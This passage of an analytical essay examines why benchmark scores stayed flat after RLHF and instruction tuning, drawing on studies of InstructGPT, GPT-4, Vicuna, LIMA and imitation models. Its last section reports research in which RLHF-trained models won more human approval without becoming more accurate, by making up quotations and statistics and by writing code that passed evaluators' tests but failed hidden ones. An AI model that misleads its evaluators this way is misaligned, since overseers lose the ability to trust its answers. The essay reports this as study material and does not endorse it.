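| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

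Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The typical change, ignoring direction, was about 5.5 points, so scores on individual exams moved considerably even though the average was flat.

Most of that movement could be chance. The 11.6-point gain on USNCO amounts to seven more correct answers out of 60, the loss on SAT Math to three fewer out of 58, and the gain on AMC 12 to three more out of 25. For a 60-question exam with scores in this range, the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 9 points. The real error is somewhat smaller because the two versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions, but several large swings would still be likely across 28 exams even if RLHF had changed nothing. The changes don't form an obvious pattern by subject either. Scores rose in chemistry and physics but fell in calculus and economics, and they rose by 12 points on AMC 12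 but fell by 4 on the easier AMC 10.

The average change is more reliable than the change on any single exam, and it is close to zero whether exams or questions are weighted equally. OpenAI weighted exams equally, though they ranged from 25 questions to more than a thousand, which gives a gain of 0.3 points. Weighting questions equally gives a loss of about 0.2 points, mainly because MKSAP then counts for nearly a third of the total.

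The test format suited the base model. OpenAI's prompt started with several solved problems, each with an explanation and an answer letter, and GPT-4 had to write an explanation for a new problem and then choose a letter. A base model can do this by continuing the pattern. For essays and other free-response questions, OpenAI mostly used a plain request, and it did not publish a comparison of the two versions on those questions. It said a fair comparison would be difficult because its method of collecting free-response answers probably favors models that can follow instructions.

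That is a fair reason for leaving them out, but it means the finding of no change covers only the half of the exams on which RLHF was least likely to help.

The exam comparison also did not include a preference test, so it doesn't show how often people would have chosen the final GPT-4 over its base version. It does show that scores stayed flat for a much stronger model, as they had for InstructGPT.

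### LLaMA and Vicuna in 2023

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena," the source of the bond-purchase example, also reports both kinds of performance for a family of models. Two university teams made Alpaca and Vicuna from Meta's LLaMA by supervised fine-tuning, without RLHF. Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website. The tests were MMLU, with five worked examples, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale.

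| Model | Fine-tuning data (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first exchanges only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all data | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
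| Vicuna-13B, all data | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |

Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised the 13B model's MMLU score by about 5 points. It raised the 7B model's score by about 12 points, to the level of the 13B base model.

The three versions of Vicuna-7B are more informative, because they differ only in their training data. With about 3,000 selected conversations, the score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while the score on MMLU's exam questions rose by only 2 points. These results look much like InstructGPT's. With all the data, roughly 77 times as much, the model gained another 10 points on MMLU and almost nothing on MT-Bench.

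The table also shows the same pattern as OpenAI's most quoted finding, on a smaller scale: a small instruct model's answers were rated above those of a larger base model with a higher benchmark score. Vicuna-7B with the selected conversations scored 37.3 on MMLU, about 10 points below LLaMA-13B, but GPT-4 graded its MT-Bench answers at 5.95 against LLaMA-13B's 2.61. Of the two base models, LLaMA-13B beat LLaMA-7B by 12 points on MMLU but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench.

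Vicuna's advantage over LLaMA depended a lot on the subject. In paired comparisons among six models, Vicuna-13B's average win rate in the humanities was 47.5% and LLaMA-13B's was 10.1%. For coding, the figures were 36.9% and 2.1%. In maths they were only 18.0% and 7.5%, and in reasoning 20.1% and 7.8%. A well-organised reply with a wrong answer is easiest to mark down in maths and reasoning, so good presentation would have helped less there. Both models also met stronger opponents, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which limited how often either could win.

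### Knowledge of population statistics in 2025

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge that exams seldom cover. Their benchmark has 169 tasks about the US population, built from ten sources such as the census and national health surveys. One task is about whether people of a given age have ever used marijuana. The researchers ask the model about a 16-year-old, for example, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options, and record the probability the model gives each letter. If "yes" gets 0.01 and "no" gets 0.03, they rescale these to 25% and 75% and compare them with the survey results.

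The score is roughly

S = 100 × max( 1 − D(model, truth) / D(baseline, truth), 0 )

where D adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and the baseline is a set of equal guesses. Suppose that 15% of 16-year-olds had used marijuana. The model's 25% and 75% would be off by 0.10 each, or 0.20 in total. Equal guesses would be off by 0.35 each, or 0.70 in total. The model would score 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.70), or about 71.

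With this style of question, the best models averaged only 22 on tasks with one background characteristic, such as age, and 17 on tasks with several. Plečko and colleagues report that instruction tuning did not substantially change the scores, with some models getting slightly better and others slightly worse.

This extends the flat pattern to newer models from several developers and to a method that requires no written answer. But the evidence would be stronger if the scores had been higher. A base model with a low score on a subject has little room to fall, and the formula counts any result worse than equal guesses as zero, so some losses would not show up.

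### Eight open models in 2026

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of eight open models, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters to a trillion in the largest, Kimi-K2. The tests included GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, and Math-500, which has 500 harder ones. Each cell of the table gives the base model's score, then the instruct model's.

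| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 → 84.8 | 83.3 → 85.8 | 75.0 → 78.0 | 73.8 → 79.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 86.5 → 72.0 | 93.3 → 90.1 | 72.0 → 86.2 | 70.2 → 81.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 → 61.9 | 73.9 → 81.3 | 29.0 → 67.2 | 33.6 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 → 67.9 | 93.0 → 96.1 | 85.8 → 73.4 | 83.0 → 83.0 |
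| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 → 67.0 | 96.2 → 97.4 | 88.8 → 78.0 | 85.2 → 84.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 → 58.2 | 95.4 → 91.5 | 52.6 → 59.8 | 53.2 → 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 → 69.9 | 97.1 → 95.8 | 89.8 → 95.2 | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 → 67.6 | 97.9 → 95.8 | 93.8 → 94.2 | 89.0 → 88.6 |
| Simple average | 88.9 → 68.7 | 91.2 → 91.7 | 73.4 → 79.0 | 71.8 → 78.4 |

With eight worked examples, the average GSM8K scores of the base and instruct versions differ by half a point. Four of the eight models got better and four got worse, which looks a lot like the GPT-4 exam results.

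On Math-500, the benefit went mostly to the small models. Llama3-3B's score rose from 29.0 to 67.2. For the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the average change was a gain of 1.2 points or a loss of 2.0 points, depending on which of two programs marked the answers. Both programs sometimes rejected correct answers. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction, and both programs rejected a bare "C" when the stored answer was "(C)". For Qwen3-14B, the gap between base and instruct was 10.8 points with one program and 0.8 with the other.

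In the first column, where the prompts had no examples, the instruct models scored about 20 points lower than the base models on average, and Llama3-70B scored almost 33 points lower. This gap is more likely to come from a problem with the test than from instruct models depending on examples in the prompt, which is how Munjal and colleagues interpret it. Four instruct models, ranging from 8 billion parameters to a trillion, all scored between 67% and 70%, while one with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85%. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic than a model with less than a thousandth of its parameters. The researchers told the instruct models to reply in JSON, a structured data format, but let the base models answer freely and used a second language model to pick the answer out of the text. A mismatch in format could easily lower a model's score by a third, and including eight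 examples in the prompt could remove the mismatch.

The scoring method also favours the base models. The study uses pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)^20

A model that solves a problem one time in ten would have an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20). If training raised its success rate to 50%, a user would notice a large difference, but pass@20 would rise only to almost 100%.

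The base models' 20 attempts were also more varied than the instruct models'. For the base models, the researchers started from the 20 most probable first tokens and continued each one separately, which forces the model to try different openings. For the instruct models, they drew ordinary random samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and 0.05 leaves very little randomness. A token that is normally twice as probable as another becomes 2^20, or about a million, times as probable. The instruct models must often have written nearly the same answer 20 times, so their pass@20 was probably close to their score for a single answer.

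If the base models had up to 20 different attempts at each problem and the instruct models effectively had one or two, the flat scores suggest that the instruct models were more reliable. The researchers acknowledge that they did not apply the same sampling to both groups and leave that to later work. They also make no claim about which part of the instruction training caused the differences.

The study's medical results deserve less weight. On MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, six of the eight base models beat their instruct versions without examples, and seven did so with one example. Kimi-K2's base model scored 76.2 to the instruct version's 70.1 without examples, and 89.4 to 74.8 with one. But the base scores of SmolLM3-3B and Llama3-3B without examples are identical to two decimal places in six of the seven categories, although different companies built the two models.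 In another table, the base scores of Qwen3-0.6B with one example match those of Qwen3-8B without examples in every category. Somebody probably copied the wrong rows. This matters because the two 3B models account for the largest gaps in the comparison without examples.

Guessing may have inflated the other base scores. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B got 93% on the diagnosis questions without examples, while the instruct version of Kimi-K2 got 68%. Clinical scores for diagnosis and risk are often small whole numbers, so 20 varied guesses will usually include the right one.

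Munjal and colleagues also argue that instruct models are brittle, because their scores dropped on a version of Math-500 altered so that the problems need a different method of solution. Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3% and Llama3-70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. However, the researchers give no scores for the base models on the altered problems. Those scores may have dropped just as much, since the alterations made the problems harder for any model.

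Nobody rated the answers in this study, so it has no preference results to compare with the scores. It covers models from 2024 and 2025, and includes the widest range of model sizes of these comparisons.

### When scores stay flat and when they don't

Flat scores are most likely when a capable base model is given worked examples and the later training has little to do with the test. GPT-4's exams met these conditions, and so did Anthropic's few-shot tests of its large models. Without worked examples, the result is hard to predict. Anthropic's large models improved, InstructGPT lost almost half its DROP score, and the eight open models had what was probably a formatting problem.

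Small models are even less predictable. Anthropic's lost points, OpenAI's 1.3B model stayed level with few-shot prompts, and Llama3-3B gained 38 points on Math-500. These results probably depend more on what developers trained the models to do than on the models' size. Anthropic's feedback came from general conversation, whereas developers of recent models often include a lot of maths in their instruction data.

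Many developers now also use reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, with a program that checks the answer in place of a reward model. This training should raise scores on maths and programming tests, so a flat result would be a sign that the training had failed or that the test was too easy to show the improvement. Several of the models in the 2026 study had almost no room to improve on GSM8K because their base scores were already 97% or 98%. But training on the subject of a test can have limited benefit, as Plečko and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on samples from the same surveys that their benchmark uses.

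The line between base and instruct models has also become less clear. OpenAI included practice problems from GSM8K and another maths benchmark in GPT-4's original training, so its base model had already had some preparation for those tests. Something similar may explain why the base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.0 on Math-500, while the base version of Llama3-70B, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored 52.6. Either Qwen's base training contained much more maths, or it contained some of the test questions. When a base model has already had this kind of practice, a small difference between the base and instruct scores doesn't mean that the practice is useless, because the developer may have moved it to an earlier stage.

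## Why did benchmark scores barely move?

The main reason is probably that the tests already showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give, while customers' prompts often didn't. The tests also covered little of what customers asked for, and the later training may have added little knowledge that a test could measure. That training also made the models worse at some tasks, which offset gains on others.

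### Test prompts make the task clear

One RTE question is whether a passage shows that magnetic-levitation trains are in commercial use, and the correct answer is "No". OpenAI's prompt gave the passage and the question and ended with "Answer:". A program then compared the probabilities of two possible next words, "Yes" and "No".

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "No", and the base model gives "No" a probability of 5% and "Yes" 3% (these numbers are invented). The other 92% goes to everything else that could come next on a web page, such as another question or a list of options. The model's answer counts as correct because "No" is more probable than "Yes". If fine-tuning raises "No" to 60% and "Yes" to 36%, the ratio is still 5 to 3, so the benchmark score doesn't change.

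Someone who pastes in the passage and asks the same question sees the reply the model generates. With these probabilities, the base model would begin its reply with "No" one time in 20, and the fine-tuned model 12 times in 20. That large improvement for the user would not be reflected in likelihood scoring at all.

According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), when base models fail on a plain request, they usually repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or answer incoherently or in some other way people dislike.

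Some of OpenAI's test prompts gave GPT-3 strong cues to answer the questions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the WSC questions came under the heading "Final Exam with Answer Key". A web page with that heading would usually have correct answers on it, so a model trained to continue web pages should tend to give them. OpenAI also cut off written replies at the first line break, so GPT-3's score didn't suffer if it would have gone on to write ten more questions. A customer would have had to read or delete them.

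The problem extends beyond OpenAI's tests. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) notes that comparing the probabilities of answer options limits which abilities a test can cover and increasingly differs from how people use language models.

### How much of the gain a prompt can recover

If unclear requests were GPT-3's main problem, adding text that makes the request clear should close much of the gap with InstructGPT. OpenAI's few-shot prefix allows a rough estimate. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and to GPT-3 with the prefix in 71%. As Elo gaps, these are

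400 × log10(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 301 points

400 × log10(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 156 points

The prefix therefore removed about 145 of the 301 points, or roughly half of InstructGPT's advantage.

This calculation assumes that preferences are transitive in a strong sense, so that Elo gaps add up. If they do, GPT-3 with the prefix should beat plain GPT-3 in about 70% of direct comparisons.

The estimate is also imprecise. At opposite ends of the 95% confidence intervals, the prefix would account for 28% of the gain if the true win rates were 82% and 75%, and 64% if they were 88% and 67%. Both errors are unlikely to be that large and in opposite directions, so the true share is probably closer to half. The share also depends on the scale used. In plain win rates, the prefix removed 14 of the 35 points by which InstructGPT exceeded 50%, or 40%.

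The prefix was also the same for every request, so someone who wrote a suitable prompt for each task might recover more than half of the gain. Most customers would presumably put less effort into their prompts than the researchers put into the prefix, and recover less.

### Customers rarely asked benchmark questions

A clear prompt still left InstructGPT winning 71% of comparisons, so something else must have contributed. One candidate is that customers wanted things the benchmarks didn't test. OpenAI's contractors sorted customers' prompts by type, with these results:

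| Type of request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (such as writing a story) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text) | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while question answering (open and closed) and classification made up about 18%. The 18% overstates the overlap with the eight language benchmarks. DROP, QuAC and SQuADv2 consist of questions about a supplied text, and most of the others involve choosing from fixed options. The closest types of prompt, closed question answering and classification, made up only about 6%. A model could have become far better at writing stories and rewriting emails without its scores on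 these benchmarks changing.

OpenAI tested whether training on benchmark-style tasks would please raters as much as training on customers' requests. It fine-tuned 175B GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions added. For each, it kept the version whose answers to customers' prompts got the highest score from the reward model. This gave both models a fair chance, since the reward model estimates what raters like. The FLAN model's reward had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so longer training probably wouldn't have helped.

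InstructGPT still won 78 ± 4% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79 ± 4% with the T0 model. The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix, but worse than the SFT model. The SFT model was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations and each of the other two on roughly 900,000 examples, so the amount of data can't explain the SFT model's lead.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives two reasons. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can easily score, and they seldom contain the variety of requests that real users make. A third possible reason is that InstructGPT's training data came from the same kind of customers as the test prompts, and from the contractors who later judged the answers, so it had learned these contractors' tastes as well as a wider range of tasks. But a second group of contractors, who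 supplied no training data, had similar preferences, so the first group's tastes can't have been very unusual.

The control models also provide a test of whether Elo gaps add up, as the estimate for the prefix assumes. Against the SFT model, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. If the gaps added up, InstructGPT would have beaten the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%. Both measured rates were about nine percentage points lower, which makes the direct Elo gaps around a third smaller than predicted. If GPT-3's results behave the same way, a direct comparison of GPT-3 with and without the prefix would show an effect larger than 145 Elo points. "Roughly half" is therefore a rough estimate of how much prompting matters, and it may be too low.

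### Does fine-tuning mostly select what a model already knows?

Benchmark scores would also stay flat if fine-tuning mainly changed which of a model's existing abilities it uses. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to teach those formats.

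To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65B version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. They wrote 200 themselves and adapted the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests varied a lot, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared answers from the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

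| Opponent | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so the crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA's result is still strong for a model trained on 1,000 examples. LIMA also did better than a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned from the same 65B LLaMA on 52,000 examples. This comparison is cleaner because LIMA and the commercial chatbots came from different base models.

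When the researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers by hand, 43 of the prompts had a training example with a related format. They then collected 20 prompts with no related example and judged 9 of the answers excellent, 7 acceptable and 4 failures. The 20% failure rate was a bit higher than the 12% among the original 50, but the difference could easily be chance. LIMA could also hold a conversation without having seen one in fine-tuning, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this.

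A weakness of the test is that the researchers wrote 230 of its 300 prompts as well as many of the training prompts. They split into two groups to keep the sets separate, but acknowledge that the groups had significant contact beforehand.

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing the predictions of base and instruct models. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruct model, answer 1,000 queries by always choosing its most probable next token. At every position, they gave its base model the query and the answer so far, then checked where the base model ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results.

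The tokens that the base model ranked low were mostly stylistic or cautious words, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". For one query, the base model gave its top rank to the answer, "Chihuahua", and to details of the dog's weight and length. The base and instruct models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. An opening such as "Thank you for asking!" seems enough to make a factual reply the likely continuation.

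In their second experiment, Lin and colleagues changed the base models' prompts but not their parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three fixed examples before every query. The answers in these examples acknowledge the question, give a detailed list of points, and end with a summary and any safety warnings. They report that base models with this prompt matched or surpassed the instruct models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat on a test of 1,000 instructions. If that is right, prompting can recover much more than the half that OpenAI's prefix recovered, at least for base models better than GPT-3.

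The token rankings are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons:

- **The base model gets help at every step.** It has to predict only the next token of an answer that the chat model has already started well. Left alone, it would have chosen a different token at more than one position in five, and its answer could have gone somewhere else entirely after the first few words.
- **All tokens count equally.** In a long explanation of a sum, the final number might be one token out of a hundred. A model that got only that token wrong would agree with a correct model 99% of the time and still give the wrong answer.

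Some evidence also contradicts a strict version of the hypothesis. With 77 times as much conversation data, Vicuna-7B gained 10 points on MMLU but almost nothing on MT-Bench. The extra data may have taught it facts or given it more practice at applying facts it already had. In either case, fine-tuning did more than select a format. The hypothesis fits InstructGPT and LIMA better, because both had small training sets with few exam-style questions.

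Both teams also found that a standard automatic measure, how well a model predicts unseen demonstrations, was a poor guide to which version people would prefer. OpenAI's SFT models got worse on this measure after one pass through the training data, but human ratings kept improving with further passes. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between the measure and answer quality, so they chose LIMA's final version by hand. Most requests have many good answers, so a model can get worse at predicting the exact words of one sample answer while getting better at writing its own.

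### Why reading-comprehension scores fell

A test prompt that makes the task clear should help the base model without hurting the instruct model. That would explain equal scores, but not why InstructGPT's zero-shot score on DROP was only a little over half of GPT-3's.

The 175B SFT model had lost as much before any reinforcement learning, and a few worked examples restored its score. The smaller SFT models followed the same pattern. At 6B, the zero-shot score fell from 20.0 to 13.2, while the few-shot score rose from 30.1 to 31.0. So the models could still find the answer in a passage, and the loss probably came from how they wrote the answer.

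A likely cause is the length of the replies. The contractors had written demonstrations for customers, who would often want a full sentence or more, while DROP's scoring favours a bare phrase. If the stored answer has k words and a reply of n words contains all of them, the F1 score is

F1 = 2k / (n + k)

A reply 2.6 times as long as the stored answer scores about 0.55, compared with 1 for an exact answer. If GPT-3's zero-shot score of 27.5 came entirely from exact answers, making each one 2.6 times as long would lower the score to about 15, which is what InstructGPT got. A four-word answer would only have to become a sentence of ten or eleven words. Worked examples in the prompt show that a short phrase is enough, which would explain why adding them removed most of the gap.

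This is an inference from the scores, but results on the other reading tests offer some support. OpenAI's prompts for SQuADv2 and QuAC could include earlier questions about the same text with their answers, so a zero-shot prompt could still show how short an answer should be. The 175B SFT model's zero-shot score fell from 64.3 to 57.7 on SQuADv2 and rose from 42.6 to 45.2 on QuAC. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the tests also differ in other ways, such as the length of their stored answers.

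Length can't explain all the losses. Plain PPO scored 52.0 on SQuADv2 with few-shot prompts, almost 18 points below GPT-3, even though the examples showed what an answer should look like. Mixing in GPT-3's original training text brought the score back to 69.9. This recovery is easier to explain if reinforcement learning had damaged the model's reading ability than if it had only made the model wordy. The SFT model also lost about five BLEU points on translation with few-shot prompts, which is hard to blame on a misunderstanding about format.

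### Chat models and trivia questions

A better way to separate style from knowledge is to have people mark the answers. Thakur and colleagues did this for 400 questions from TriviaQA, using the base and chat versions of four models. All the models saw five worked examples, and the chat models were also told to answer in a few words. The markers had instructions to ignore padding, so a correct answer that began with "Thanks for asking this question!" still counted as correct.

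The table shows the percentage of correct answers under three ways of marking. In each cell, the base model's score comes first.

| Model | Identical to a stored answer | Contains a stored answer | Human marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 46.8 → 24.0 | 50.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 → 20.3 | 57.3 → 44.0 | 71.8 → 60.8 |
| Llama-2 13B | 56.0 → 0.3 | 60.0 → 46.3 | 72.8 → 56.5 |
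| Llama-2 70B | 63.8 → 36.3 | 68.0 → 59.5 | 83.8 → 72.3 |
| Simple average | 56.5 → 20.2 | 59.0 → 47.2 | 72.7 → 61.4 |

When an answer had to be identical to a stored one, the chat version of Llama-2 13B got one question right out of 400. People marked 226 of its answers correct. On average, human marking reduced the gap between base and chat models from 36 points to 11, so about two-thirds of the apparent loss came from the marking method. The choice of grader made a similar difference to some of the Math-500 results in the 2026 study. (One of the Mistral base model's scores must be wrong, because an answer that is identical to a stored one also contains it.)

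The remaining 11 points are harder to dismiss. On almost 14% of the questions, the 70B base model was right and the 70B chat model was wrong, while the reverse was true on only 2.5%. Thakur and colleagues sorted the two models' mistakes and found that the chat model much more often gave a plausible but wrong name. Asked who was the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs, the base model correctly answered Sunil Gavaskar, while the chat model named Sachin Tendulkar, a more famous batsman of a later generation. The chat model didn't give more unparseable answers, which it might have done if it had misunderstood the prompt.

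The researchers conclude that the chat models had "unlearned" some knowledge. They may be right, but a wrong name doesn't prove that a model has lost the right one. Fine-tuning might instead have made obscure facts harder to recall with this particular prompt, though a user who asks once would get the same wrong answer. Asking each question in several different ways would help distinguish the two explanations.

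The finding fits Anthropic's 2022 results, where TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which the large models did not improve after RLHF. TriviaQA depends on recalling individual facts, so it should be especially sensitive to this kind of loss. An exam that also tests reasoning might show no overall change because better reasoning made up for worse recall. That could have happened with GPT-4's exams, but the results by subject don't show a clear enough pattern to tell.

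### Reducing the alignment tax

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from the one behind URIAL, treats the tax as forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations with ChatGPT. They then had it write several answers to each prompt, trained it on the answer a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process.

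As the reward rose, scores kept falling on SQuAD, DROP and French-to-English translation, where InstructGPT had lagged behind GPT-3. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested only those questions early in training would have seen no loss. The researchers measured losses relative to scores at the end of supervised fine-tuning, so their figures leave out any damage from that stage, when most of InstructGPT's zero-shot loss on DROP occurred.

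They compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising large changes to the parameters, and restricting training to a small set of added parameters. All of them reduced the forgetting, and all of them also lowered the reward. The best compromise was usually the simplest method, model averaging, which takes a weighted average of every parameter before and after reinforcement learning:

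θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

If a parameter was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.25. A developer can try many values of α without further training and pick the one that preserves benchmark scores with the least loss of reward.

The researchers also tested replay, which means mixing in original training text, as OpenAI did for PPO-ptx. Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. But they used at most four times as much original text as reinforcement-learning data, while OpenAI had used eight times as much. Replay might therefore have done better with more text, though that would require more computing. It also requires access to the original training data, which many developers of open models don't publish. OpenAI adds that replay may reinforce unwanted behavior found in the original text.

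The effect of averaging varied across the network. In the layers closest to the input, it improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The researchers suggest that those layers handle basic features of language that all the tasks share, so combining two versions gives the model a richer set of features. They then divided the network into several blocks, and choosing a separate α for each gave a better compromise than a single α. The improvement held for other training methods and for Mistral-7B, where a separate preference model and GPT-4 judged the answers.

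## Did raters prefer better help or better style?

Some of the gain was better help, because GPT-3 often hadn't attempted the task at all. The rest is harder to judge, because raters may have been rewarding style. If fine-tuning had improved little except tone, length and apparent confidence, one would expect the same preference gains, and the flat benchmark scores would be accurate.

### Copying ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

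The best-known evidence for this reading comes from open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations people had shared online. Then 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

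But training on the conversations didn't improve scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, or Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, the 13B model fell from 20% to 15% and the 7B model from 17% to 10%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Adding more conversations didn't improve the scores, and after a point it stopped improving the crowd workers' ratings. Starting from a larger base model improved both.

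The imitation models had clearly learned something, though. The researchers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt to show how close a match was possible.

| Measure | LLaMA | Imitation model (150M tokens) | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
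| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE (both are ways of training a program by trial and error). The imitation model's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. The researchers judged ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the imitation model's completely wrong. A crowd worker without a machine learning background would have been unlikely to notice the difference in accuracy.

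This is good evidence that style can hide a lack of knowledge from raters. It's weaker evidence about InstructGPT, because the raters compared the imitation models with ChatGPT rather than with LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues say that the base models often failed to follow instructions and that the imitation models stayed on task. Staying on task is an improvement in help that their benchmarks weren't designed to measure.

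The drop on Natural Questions may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a stored one. In the TriviaQA study, this method made the chat models look far worse than human markers found them. Only one kind of training raised the score, to 27% for the 13B model. It used 6,000 questions with answers of a few words, so those models had practised the format as well as the facts.

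The flat MMLU scores are also puzzling because Zheng and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score by 9 to 12 points by training it on similar conversations. The imitation paper reports a learning rate of 0.002, about 200 times the rate OpenAI used for its smaller SFT models. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, so if 0.002 isn't a misprint, the training itself may have damaged LLaMA's existing knowledge.

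### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the objection more directly, using tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program. People then judged whether the answers and programs the models produced before and after RLHF were correct.

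The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who got three minutes per question. The programming task had ten students with Python experience, who got ten minutes and could run the programs on tests of their own. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgments. They used two reward models for the reading task, one fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.

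| Task and source of reward | Approval, change in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators of the reading task did worse than a coin flip. Evaluators hadn't reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs.

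After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and was easier to recognise as wrong.

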